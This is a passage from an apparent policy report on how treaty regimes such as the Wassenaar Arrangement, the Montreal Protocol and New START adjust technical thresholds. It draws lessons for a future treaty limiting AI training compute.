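The Commission wanted a single EU list that included the blocked items, but its legal power to adopt one was doubtful. In January 2024 it wrote that the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of the international groups, except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance. That spring, ministers discussed a new law. According to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024), the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed the ministers' commitment to adopt controls that had been agreed multilaterally but whose "formal adoption" Russia had blocked.

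In the end the Commission did not need a new law, because it already had the power to update the EU list to match commitments that member states accept as members of groups like Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, also as members of Wassenaar. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites and implements both these commitments and the decisions that the groups had made in 2024.

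This is a generous reading of the Commission's power. The Wassenaar members had reached no collective agreement on the additional items, and Cyprus, an EU member, does not belong to Wassenaar. But every EU member state had consented, which is more than a majority vote would have required.

The Commission adopted the list on 8 September 2025. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, could have stopped it by objecting within two months, but neither did. The procedure works much like tacit acceptance, except that the objection must come from an EU institution. The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of delegated act. The update gave the blocked items their own "500" series of entry numbers; quantum computers, for example, became entry 4A506. The items came under EU-wide control about two and a half years after Spain had acted alone, but only 176 days after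 the member states reported their agreement.

The EU used the same method again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September update combined the groups' 2025 decisions with further commitments by member states, including controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. Britain's regulations were also due to include both kinds of change. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes the controls on emerging technology as part of the country's "wider international commitments".

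### A rescue or a split

Supporters see the parallel controls as a way to save work that Russia would otherwise have wasted. The discussions in Vienna had already given the governments a shared technical basis for their own controls. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, calling the EU's step "vital for the economic security of European companies". A common EU position also makes it harder for an outside power to pressure one country. The Netherlands, for example, had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines by its company ASML under American pressure.

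Critics worry that the common list will matter less. Hogan Lovells warns that national lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company may have to classify the same machine several times. SIPRI says that controls adopted outside the groups also disrupt the technical assessment and information exchange that the groups built up over decades. Bromley and Maletta direct this criticism mainly at the United States and China, which have used export controls as bargaining tools, and they count the EU among those most interested in keeping the system going. But a government facing new restrictions may not see much difference between a control that 41 members support and one that a few of them created for commercial reasons.

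The split could also affect countries outside the arrangement. György Molnár, who heads its secretariat, calls the lists a global standard and a public good in his *General Debate Statement* (2026), and says the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. A country that copies the Wassenaar list gets the entry on metal powders but nothing on quantum computers. It would have to find the missing entries in the EU's list or a national one, and might reasonably ask why it should adopt controls that the arrangement has not adopted.

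The case for seeing the parallel controls as a rescue still seems stronger, at least while Russia keeps its veto. Without them, the members would have kept a common list that left out some of the most important new technologies. The EU's update also reduced the fragmentation that the national lists had caused. The Netherlands, for instance, amended its own measures within days to fit the new EU list. Some fragmentation remains because member states can still keep separate lists. The Commission published a new compilation of these lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

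How well such controls work depends on who makes the product. The Netherlands and Japan produce much of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so their controls can be effective without Russia's consent. Controls on metal 3D printers are harder to make effective, because China has its own manufacturers and is not a member of Wassenaar.

The same approach would be less useful for limiting AI training. Suppliers can refuse to sell to a state that vetoed an export control, but a state that vetoed a lower compute threshold could keep training models above it.

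## Raising the limits on exports of high-performance computers

The United States and its allies have long required companies to get a licence before exporting computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Governments have raised that limit about a dozen times since 1994. In 2006 they also replaced the unit used to measure speed, because it no longer distinguished supercomputers from racks of ordinary machines.

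### Two measures of speed

Until 2006 the limit used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, explains how to calculate it. The exporter first works out how fast each processor calculates, from the time it takes to add or multiply two numbers. The exporter then adjusts for word length, the number of bits in each number, by multiplying the speed by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds. Finally, the exporter combines the results for all the processors in the machine.

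The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Its unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), where one teraflops is a trillion such operations per second. The formula is

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors).

A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which suits many scientific simulations. A cluster of 100 ordinary processors that can each do 24 billion operations a second has a peak speed of 2.4 teraflops. This counts as 0.72 WT, just under the first limit of 0.75. A vector machine with the same peak speed counts as 2.16 WT and needs a licence.

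### Clusters of ordinary processors

The limit applied to individual machines, but buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. In December 2000 the limit for China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that were easy to buy, according to *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office). One of the clusters in the report was at a research centre in India, a country the limit was supposed to cover.

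Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because the staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand without a vendor's software. But Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

The formula could overstate a computer's scientific performance by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the renamed export-control office. The formula counted the extra circuits that cheap processors had gained for short-word operations, which help with sound and video. It also underrated vector machines, which the government considered more important for national security.

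From 1999, experts suggested alternatives, such as counting processors or measuring how fast data moved between them. These were hard to define or required companies to reveal more trade secrets. The US government settled on adjusted peak performance after a review in 2004 and proposed a limit of 0.75 WT to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005. The members, who decide by consensus, agreed to it that December. Replacing the unit took about five years from GAO's report, but only eight months at Wassenaar.

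Clusters remained uncontrollable under the new measure, which gave ordinary processors a low weight and so let more clusters be exported without a licence. The controls concentrated on the specialised machines that only American and Japanese companies made. This distinction soon mattered less, because by 2012 chipmakers' ordinary commercial processors were going into high-performance computers. Almost all of these computers used multi-core processors by then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), which also had to clarify how to count graphics chips and other accelerators.

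### The limits from 1994 to 2023

The table shows the limit for countries that the United States treated as a security concern. It leaves out two smaller increases, in July 1999 and February 2000.

| US change | Limit | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 260 MTOPS | CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | None |
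| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | None |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | None |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Wassenaar followed in December 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar, December 2005 |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar, December 2009 |
| July 2012 | 3.0 WT | Wassenaar, December 2011 |
| 2014 | 8.0 WT | Wassenaar, December 2013 |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar, December 2015 |
| Between 2016 and 2021 | 29 WT | Wassenaar |
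| March 2023 | 70 WT | Wassenaar, December 2021 |

The United States sometimes acted before Wassenaar. It announced the level of 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), but Wassenaar did not raise its list to that level until December. The American list followed a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

The increase to 70 WT seems to be the most recent. The members expected it to leave room for a few years' growth, and AEB's summary of the EU's November 2026 update includes no new computer limit.

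The limits for some countries did not rise. In 1994 the United States required a licence to send Iran or Syria any computer of 6 MTOPS or more. The equivalent limit in 2006 was 0.00001 WT, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. The limit could stay that low because the aim was to keep nearly all computers out of those countries.

Officials also forgot to update some provisions. One exempted certain sales of computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a 30-day notice to Congress. After the main control level passed 500 MTOPS in 1998, the exemption covered nothing, but it stayed in the regulations until 2006. The outdated exemption did no harm, but a treaty that repeats a threshold in several places could end up with conflicting limits.

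### Faster or slower than the chips

From February 1994 to April 2006 the limit rose from 260 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of about 730. From then until March 2023 it rose from 0.75 to 70 WT, a factor of 93. For comparison, an Intel Pentium from 1994 could do about 0.1 billion floating-point operations a second. An Intel server chip from mid-2006 could do 24 billion, and one from January 2023 about 3,650 billion. These are theoretical peaks at each chip's standard clock speed.

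| Period | Average yearly growth of the limit | Average yearly growth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2006 | 72% | 56% |
| 2006 to 2023 | 31% | 35% |
| 1994 to 2023 | 47% | 44% |

The last row equates 190,000 MTOPS with 0.75 WT. This slightly understates the limit's growth, because some computers above the old limit fell below the new one.

Over the whole period, the limit grew at almost the same rate as the performance of ordinary processors. It grew faster in the first twelve years, partly because it started from a strict Cold War level and partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. After 2006 it fell slightly behind. A machine needed about 104 of the 2006 chips to reach that year's limit, but only 64 of the 2023 chips to reach 70 WT.

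The official reasons for the increases fit this pattern. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited new eight-core processors. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that servers with 32 processors, which banks and hospitals increasingly wanted, were close to the 29 WT limit and would pass it with the next generation of chips. Thirty-two of the 2023 chips come to about 35 WT.

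### The wait for Congress

The defense authorization act for 1998 requires the President to report to Congress and then wait before raising the limit for countries of concern. Congress does not have to approve the increase, but the wait gives it time to pass a law against it.

The wait before a higher notification level took effect was originally 180 days. In August 2000 the President raised the licensing level to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but until February 2001 exporters still had to notify the Commerce Department of planned sales above 12,500 MTOPS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State could each force an exporter to apply for a licence by objecting within ten days. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

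The 60-day wait was a small part of the delay. Wassenaar agreed to 70 WT in December 2021, but the Commerce Department, which by then prepared the report on the President's behalf, did not send it until 13 January 2023. The increase took effect 60 days later, about fifteen months after the agreement. For the increase agreed in December 2009, the report went to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The government moved faster on the 2011 increase, reporting it after three months and putting it into effect after about seven. The delay for the increase to 12.5 WT was about nine months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

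### GAO's criticism and the government's reply

The President's report must cover whether other countries can supply computers with performance between the old and new limits, all militarily significant uses of computers at the new limit, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found fault with the reports between 1999 and 2006.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the President had implied a larger foreign supply of high-performance computers than the evidence supported, since American companies and their partners dominated the market. GAO's February 2000 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, added that the government had never clearly explained which security interests the limits protected.

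The most detailed exchange concerned the move to 0.75 WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had collected a lot of data but had not recorded how they derived that number from it. For foreign supply, they had relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on information that owners submit. The President's report gave only selected examples of military uses, so it could not assess their effect on security. GAO also found that, of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for countries of concern since 2002 with extensive conditions on their use, 28 would need no licence and have no conditions under the new limit.

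The Commerce Department replied that specialists around the world relied on the Top500, and that a company caught exaggerating would lose credibility and sales. Of the 500 machines on the latest list, 360 were clusters. The Defense Department said its own tests had given results consistent with the ranking. It said a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many uses and computers changed too fast, so it had looked at 94 systems that the US government used for military and nuclear research. It said people did national security work on everything from desktop machines to supercomputers, so export controls could keep only the most efficient and reliable computers from an adversary.

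GAO disagreed, replying that a computer too old for the Pentagon could still be useful to another country's weapons programme. It added that if the required analysis was impractical, the government should have told Congress and asked it to change the law.

GAO had the better argument about the law and the missing records. The government was probably right that a much lower limit would have achieved little, and GAO's own findings on clusters supported this. Buyers could assemble something similar to a supercomputer from uncontrolled parts, so the controls could fail even if no foreign company sold a rival machine. Few sales were at stake, too. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 2006 change to cut licence applications for these computers by about 90%, which meant six fewer over six months.

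### An AI limit that may have to fall

Governments based the export limit on which computers they thought they could still keep from other countries, so they raised it as faster machines spread. The limit never marked the speed at which a computer became dangerous, since a weapons simulation that ran on a 1,500 MTOPS machine in 1994 would still have run on one in 2006.

A compute threshold meant to prevent dangerous AI would have to reflect the danger itself, so it may have to fall as training methods improve. When export limits became outdated, they were too strict, so manufacturers lost sales and had a reason to press for an increase. An AI threshold would instead become too lax, and the developers who were first to notice might prefer to leave it unchanged.

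Waiting periods in Congress and vetoes by Wassenaar members kept the stricter export limit in force while they delayed or blocked an increase. If an AI threshold needed to be lowered, the same rules would keep the laxer limit in force. A procedure that is cautious when controls are being relaxed could therefore be dangerous when they need to be tightened.

Cheaper hardware would still bring smaller data centres in more countries under the rule, and governments could again argue that the machines were too common to control. Developers might also get around the unit of measurement, as buyers did with clusters, for instance by dividing a large training run into several that each stay below the threshold.

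The treaty would then need a new way of counting computation as well as a new threshold. Wassenaar's members could change both in one decision because the formula and the limit were in the same list. If an AI treaty put the threshold in an annex but the counting method in its main articles, the parties could lower the threshold quickly but could still need years of ratification to change the method.

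## Binding adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals each country may produce and use. Its parties can tighten those limits through adjustments, which bind even parties that voted against them. They have adopted seven rounds of adjustments since 1990, apparently without ever needing a vote. In the United States, a 2006 court ruling cast doubt on how far decisions by an international meeting can become part of domestic law.

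### Adjustments and amendments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists chemicals that damage the ozone layer and sets a timetable for phasing out each group. Under Article 2, paragraph 9, the parties can adjust the timetable for a listed chemical. They can also adjust its ozone-depleting potential, a number that expresses how much harm a tonne of it does, so one procedure covers both the limit and the unit of measurement, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 1995, for example, they lowered the ozone-depleting potential of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6.

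Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The timetables, which the parties can change by adjustment, are in the protocol's main articles, and the lists of chemicals are in its annexes, so here the main articles are easier to change than the annexes. The drafters chose the procedure according to the kind of change, not its place in the treaty.

The parties have amended the protocol five times, and ratification has been slow and uneven. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), 186 of the protocol's 191 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment by then, but only 132 had ratified the 1999 one. The latest, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It entered into force in 2019, and the United States ratified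 it in October 2022. Because the protocol now covers HFCs, the parties can speed up their phase-down by adjustment.

An adjustment presumably cannot bind a party to limits on a chemical if that party never ratified the amendment that added the chemical to the Protocol. "Binding on all parties" therefore means all parties that have already accepted some control on the chemical. In an AI treaty, lowering an existing compute threshold would be like an adjustment, while adding a capability threshold would be more like an amendment.

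### Article 2, paragraph 9

The process starts with a scientific review under Article 6, which requires the parties to assess the control measures at least every four years using reports from expert panels. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment as a last resort by a vote of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The depositary notifies all parties of the decision, and it enters into force for everyone six months later unless the decision sets another date. A party that objects cannot exempt itself by entering a reservation, as it could under CITES, so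 its only legal way out is to leave the protocol.

Suppose 150 parties vote, 100 of them developing countries. The developing countries could reach the two-thirds threshold of 100 votes by themselves, but the proposal would still fail without votes from at least 26 of the 50 developed countries. This means 25 developed countries, a sixth of the parties voting, could block an adjustment.

The original rule favoured large users of the chemicals by requiring two thirds of the votes, from parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption, much as the shipping conventions give weight to tonnage. The parties replaced it with the double majority in the 1990 amendment, according to the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. China and India had not yet joined, and a rule that counted consumption would have given developing countries little influence over limits on their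 future industries.

The time from adoption to entry into force has varied with how quickly the depositary sent the notice. The parties adopted the 2018 adjustment on 9 November, and the United Nations notified them on 21 December in *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), so it took effect six months later, on 21 June 2019, 224 days after adoption. The first adjustments took 251 days, from 29 June 1990 to 7 March 1991. Including the six months' notice before adoption, the whole procedure takes a little over a year.

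### Seven rounds of adjustments

The list of meetings in the table comes from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Phase-out dates are for industrial countries unless marked otherwise.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Phase out CFCs (coolants and aerosol propellants) and halons (used in fire extinguishers) by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring those dates forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons |
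| Vienna, 1995 | Lower the cap on HCFCs, the main replacements for CFCs, and phase out methyl bromide by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Bring the methyl bromide date forward to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Reduce the extra amounts that industrial countries could make to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | Phase out HCFCs faster |
| Quito, 2018 | Allow a few more uses of HCFCs during the last years of the phase-out |

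Adjustments can loosen controls as well as tighten them. The Quito decision let countries use small amounts of HCFCs to service fire-fighting equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns. Most other adjustments tightened the limits, and the parties changed the dates for CFCs twice in under three years. If those changes had been amendments, the second could easily have come up for ratification before the first had taken effect.

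### The faster phase-out of HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs, and industry adopted them as a temporary replacement in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The parties first controlled them in 1992, on a slow timetable. By the early 2000s, production in China and India was rising as CFC production once had. In September 2007 the parties met in Montreal and agreed to end HCFC production sooner.

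| | Before 2007 | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries: freeze | 2016, at the 2015 level | 2013, at the average for 2009 and 2010 |
| Developing countries: cuts before the end date | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries: end date | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing old equipment until 2040 |
| Industrial countries: consumption | Cuts of 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 99.5% by 2020, ending in 2030 | Cuts of 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, ending in 2020, with 0.5% for servicing until 2030 |
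| Industrial countries: production | Frozen from 2004, with no end date | The same cuts and end date as for consumption |

The deal brought both end dates forward by ten years. This made little difference to consumers in industrial countries, whose HCFC use would have fallen by 99.5% by 2020 anyway. EFCTC (2007), a European industry group, noted that EU law was already stricter than the new timetable. Developing countries gave up much more, because the old rules would have let them keep using HCFCs at the 2015 level for another 25 years.

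The evidence came from the expert panels. In 2006 the scientific panel reported that chlorine in the atmosphere would return to its pre-1980 level 10 to 15 years later than scientists had thought. The parties then asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which studies substitutes and their feasibility, what they could gain from faster action. In UNEP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007), the panel's 17-member task force compared three timetables for developing countries. The savings below are for refrigeration and air conditioning up to 2050. The first column weights each chemical by its harm to the ozone layer.

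| Timetable | Ozone-depleting emissions avoided (weighted tonnes) | Greenhouse gases avoided (billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in 2012, end in 2040 | 75,000 | 2.9 |
| Steady cuts from 2021 to 2030 | 348,000 | 13.4 |
| Steady cuts from 2016 to 2025 | 468,000 | 18.0 |

The task force estimated that a faster phase-out could bring the recovery of the ozone layer forward by up to 3.3 years. It assumed that developing countries would otherwise have used the full amount the old rules allowed until 2040, and acknowledged that this assumption could be seen as maximising the benefits. It did not estimate costs, which was a serious gap because governments were about to decide who would pay. The timetable they chose falls between the two options with steady cuts.

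The experts' report also came out late, in August, although the six-month rule required governments to submit proposals by about the middle of March. The Montreal meeting considered six proposals, from Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius, the United States, Argentina with Brazil, and Iceland with Norway and Switzerland. The final text was a compromise that nobody had circulated six months earlier, so in practice states get six months' notice of the subject but not of the exact terms.

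### How the funding brought agreement

China was the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of a faster phase-out. Some producers in developing countries also had a financial reason to keep making HCFCs. Making the most common one creates a strong greenhouse gas as a by-product, and companies could earn carbon credits for destroying it. The task force calculated that the credits could bring in more money than selling the HCFC.

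Through the protocol's Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, industrial countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. By 2007 the fund had received pledges of more than $2 billion. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new timetable and the money, while Japan was willing to maintain payments but not to increase them. In the bargain recorded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that funding would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs". They also told the fund to revise its rules on plants built after 1995 and on "second conversions", which would help companies that had already switched from CFCs to HCFCs.

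Adjustments bind developing countries, but the protocol gives them some protection if the promised funding does not arrive. Under Article 5, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the funding was inadequate. The parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter.

A smaller group negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday. The last disagreement was over which base years to measure cuts from. The United States wanted 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later. They settled on the later years in return for larger cuts. The drawback of a future base year is that a country can get a higher limit by making more of the chemical in the meantime.

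The meeting adopted the adjustment by consensus late on Friday 21 September, and the adjustment entered into force the following May. Russia said that it would have difficulty complying and could get no money from the fund, but it did not try to stop the decision. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a Russian objection would have been enough to block it. Under the Protocol, the other parties could have outvoted Russia, which may have made a formal objection seem pointless. With enough support from other developing countries, they could have outvoted China too. But imposing a phase-out on the country whose factories had to carry it out would have made little sense, so the money probably did more than the voting rule to secure China's agreement.

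The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* estimates that the deal would reduce HCFC emissions between 2010 and 2040 by 47% compared with the earlier commitments.

### Why states agreed to be bound

Several features of the protocol made the risk of being outvoted acceptable. The most important is probably that adjusting a timetable settles a narrow question, how fast to phase out a chemical. By that point, each party has accepted that the chemical is harmful and should be controlled, and the preamble names elimination as the ultimate objective. A state that joins can therefore estimate the worst outcome, which is losing a chemical earlier than it expected.

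The regular assessments also make changes more predictable. Companies know that experts will review the timetables within four years, so they have a reason to start work on substitutes before any new limit. Some members of the technology panel work for companies in the affected industries, which makes their judgment of what is feasible more credible to other companies but also creates conflicts of interest. In 2005, Canada proposed guidelines for disclosing such conflicts, but the parties put off the decision.

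Payment matters most to developing countries, as the 2007 negotiations showed. Leaving the protocol would also be costly, because Article 4 restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. An outvoted state would have to weigh the cost of a faster phase-out against the loss of that trade.

Still, nobody knows how well the voting rule would work in a serious dispute, because no large producer has ever lost a vote on an adjustment and then had to close its factories. The record does show that states will accept the possibility of being outvoted, at least where the other parties try hard to avoid outvoting them.

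### Methyl bromide in an American court

An adjustment, like a change to the chemical weapons schedules, binds companies only through domestic law. The leading American case concerns a related kind of decision, on exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide. Farmers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting. The 1997 adjustment required industrial countries to stop making and using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow.

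The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. There they approved 8,942 tonnes for American critical uses, of which 7,659 could come from new production and the rest from existing stocks. They also said that countries should take account of available stocks and keep critical uses to a minimum.

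The EPA then issued a rule allowing the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency should have subtracted existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole American allocation, and should not have let other users draw on them. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

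The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' decisions were "post-ratification side agreements" and not law within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, the statute that carries out the protocol. The protocol provided that the parties would agree on critical uses but did not specify the conditions, so the court reasoned that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting it. The court called this an "agreement to agree", which other governments could enforce by negotiation but NRDC could not enforce in court.

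The judges also worried that treating the decisions as law would raise constitutional problems, because either Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or the parties could amend a treaty without the Senate. They compared the decisions to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They said nobody would think that the later agreement had changed American law. The court avoided ruling on the constitutional question by reading the statute and the protocol as creating a political commitment.

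### What the ruling leaves open for adjustments

Both sides agreed that the decisions on exemptions were not adjustments, so the court did not decide the status of adjustments. Adjustments have a stronger basis in American law than those decisions. The protocol expressly makes them binding on all parties, and the Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The ban on methyl bromide came from an adjustment, and the court treated it as valid, although Congress had also passed a law in 1998 to put it into effect.

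The constitutional objection could be stronger too. If Congress accepts future adjustments in advance, it lets a meeting of foreign governments change what an American statute requires. A defender could answer that the Senate approved a treaty containing this procedure, that Congress can always change the statute, and that an American agency has to write the rule that companies follow. The EPA issued such a rule in December 2009 for the first cuts under the 2007 adjustment. These answers seem good, but the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

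Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the protocol's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter, so a later adjustment would not have changed the instruction. A country joining an AI treaty could likewise write its statute to refer either to whatever threshold is in force or to the threshold on a fixed date. A fixed date would avoid the constitutional problem but bring back the kind of delay Canada had with its copied list of chemicals.

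Lawyers disagreed about how much the case had decided. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and relied on the protocol's wording, leaving aside the constitutional discussion. The American Journal of International Law's case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), likewise describes the constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, stresses that NRDC would have lost even if the EPA had allowed more than the parties did.

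Another reply, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) on the international law blog Opinio Juris, accepts that NRDC could not sue but questions whether decisions of international organisations are only political commitments, as the court described the decisions in this case. The court did not need to describe them that way, since a state can have an obligation to other states that its own courts will not enforce. If other courts took the description literally, it could weaken decisions that are clearly meant to be binding under their treaties.

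Wiersema (2023), in *The New International Law Makers*, distinguishes two kinds of changes made by treaty bodies. Some require each state's consent or let it opt out, and these fit easily into traditional categories of law. Others take effect by consensus or majority, with no opt-out for a state that disagrees, and their legal status is harder to explain. The exemption decisions are of the second kind. Adjustments also lack an opt-out, but the protocol itself makes them binding.

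Later events partly supported the court's belief in negotiation. At the same 2007 meeting where they sped up the HCFC phase-out, the parties allowed the United States 20% less methyl bromide for 2009 than it had requested. They set the amount at 3,962 tonnes "minus available stocks", a deduction that was much of what NRDC had asked the court to enforce.

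## Technical changes in nuclear arms control and safeguards

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. A commission of the two countries could change the treaty's technical details in a day, but not its limits. The commission stopped meeting more than three years before the treaty expired. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can update two lists for more than 130 countries at once, but it has apparently never done so.

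### Limits and procedures in New START

Article II of the treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026), limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A long Protocol with its own annexes covered definitions, data exchanges and inspections. The Protocol was legally part of the treaty, and the two countries ratified both together.

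Under Article XV, both countries had to ratify an amendment, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But if a change to the Protocol did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", the two governments could agree on it through their delegations to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, without ratification.

The ceilings failed this test both because they were in the main articles and because changing them would have changed how many weapons each country could keep. The wording also prevented indirect changes. The Protocol contained the definitions, so the commission might otherwise have loosened the ceilings without touching Article II, by redefining "deployed" to exclude missiles on submarines in port.

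The clause did not define "substantive" or let an outside body decide what it meant. In practice, a change was technical if both delegations agreed that it was.

START I, the 1991 treaty that came before New START, applied the same test through a similar commission. After the Soviet Union broke up, START I had five parties, and all of them had to consent to a commission agreement before it entered into force. Until then, those that had consented could observe the agreement, provided it did not alter rights or obligations under the treaty.

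### What the commission changed

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission signed eight agreements between February 2012 and October 2017, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). All eight entered into force on the day of signature, and three used the power in Article XV to make technical changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | A new deadline for the yearly discussion of missile-test data, 120 days into the year |
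| April 2017 | A revised list of American radiation detectors, with new rules on sealing and maintaining detectors |
| October 2017 | Different reporting periods in 2018 for data on each country's forces |

The 2017 list allowed inspectors two neutron detectors and two electronic counters. If a check showed that a detector could measure radiation other than neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country. This rule presumably protected secrets about warhead design, which gamma rays can reveal.

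The ceilings began to apply on 5 February 2018, in the middle of a regular six-month reporting period. The agreement ended that period the same day so that each country would report its forces as they stood when the ceilings took effect.

The other five agreements did not rely on Article XV. One listed equipment for playing back missile-test data, including a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. Another concerned the covers that hide the warheads on American Trident missiles during an inspection. It required two measurements of the cover's position, with an average within three centimetres of a benchmark. The commission could therefore set numerical limits, as long as they were used only to help inspectors check compliance.

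In September 1997, the body that oversaw the 1972 treaty on missile defence produced agreements on which defences the treaty allowed, including speed limits, in kilometres per second, for interceptors and test targets. These limits were technical in form but affected which defences each country could build. In 2000, the Russian parliament refused to let START II, a treaty on further nuclear cuts, take effect until the United States ratified the 1997 agreements, according to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The United States never ratified them, and START II did not enter into force.

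### A compute ceiling under the same test

By this standard, a ceiling on training compute would be substantive, because lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would ban previously legal training runs. Moving the number to an annex would not change this, because the test also depends on what a change does. A threshold that only triggers reporting is a closer case, but lowering it would still create new duties for governments and developers.

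Changing the method of counting could be substantive too. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Fifty bombers that could carry 12 weapons each counted as 50 warheads. If the treaty had counted every weapon they could carry, the total would have been 600, more than a third of the 1,550 allowed. The drafters put these counting rules in the main articles, where the commission could not change them. An AI treaty would have a similar problem with chips that work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. If it counted an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP instead of a whole one, developers could do twice as many 8-bit operations under the same ceiling.

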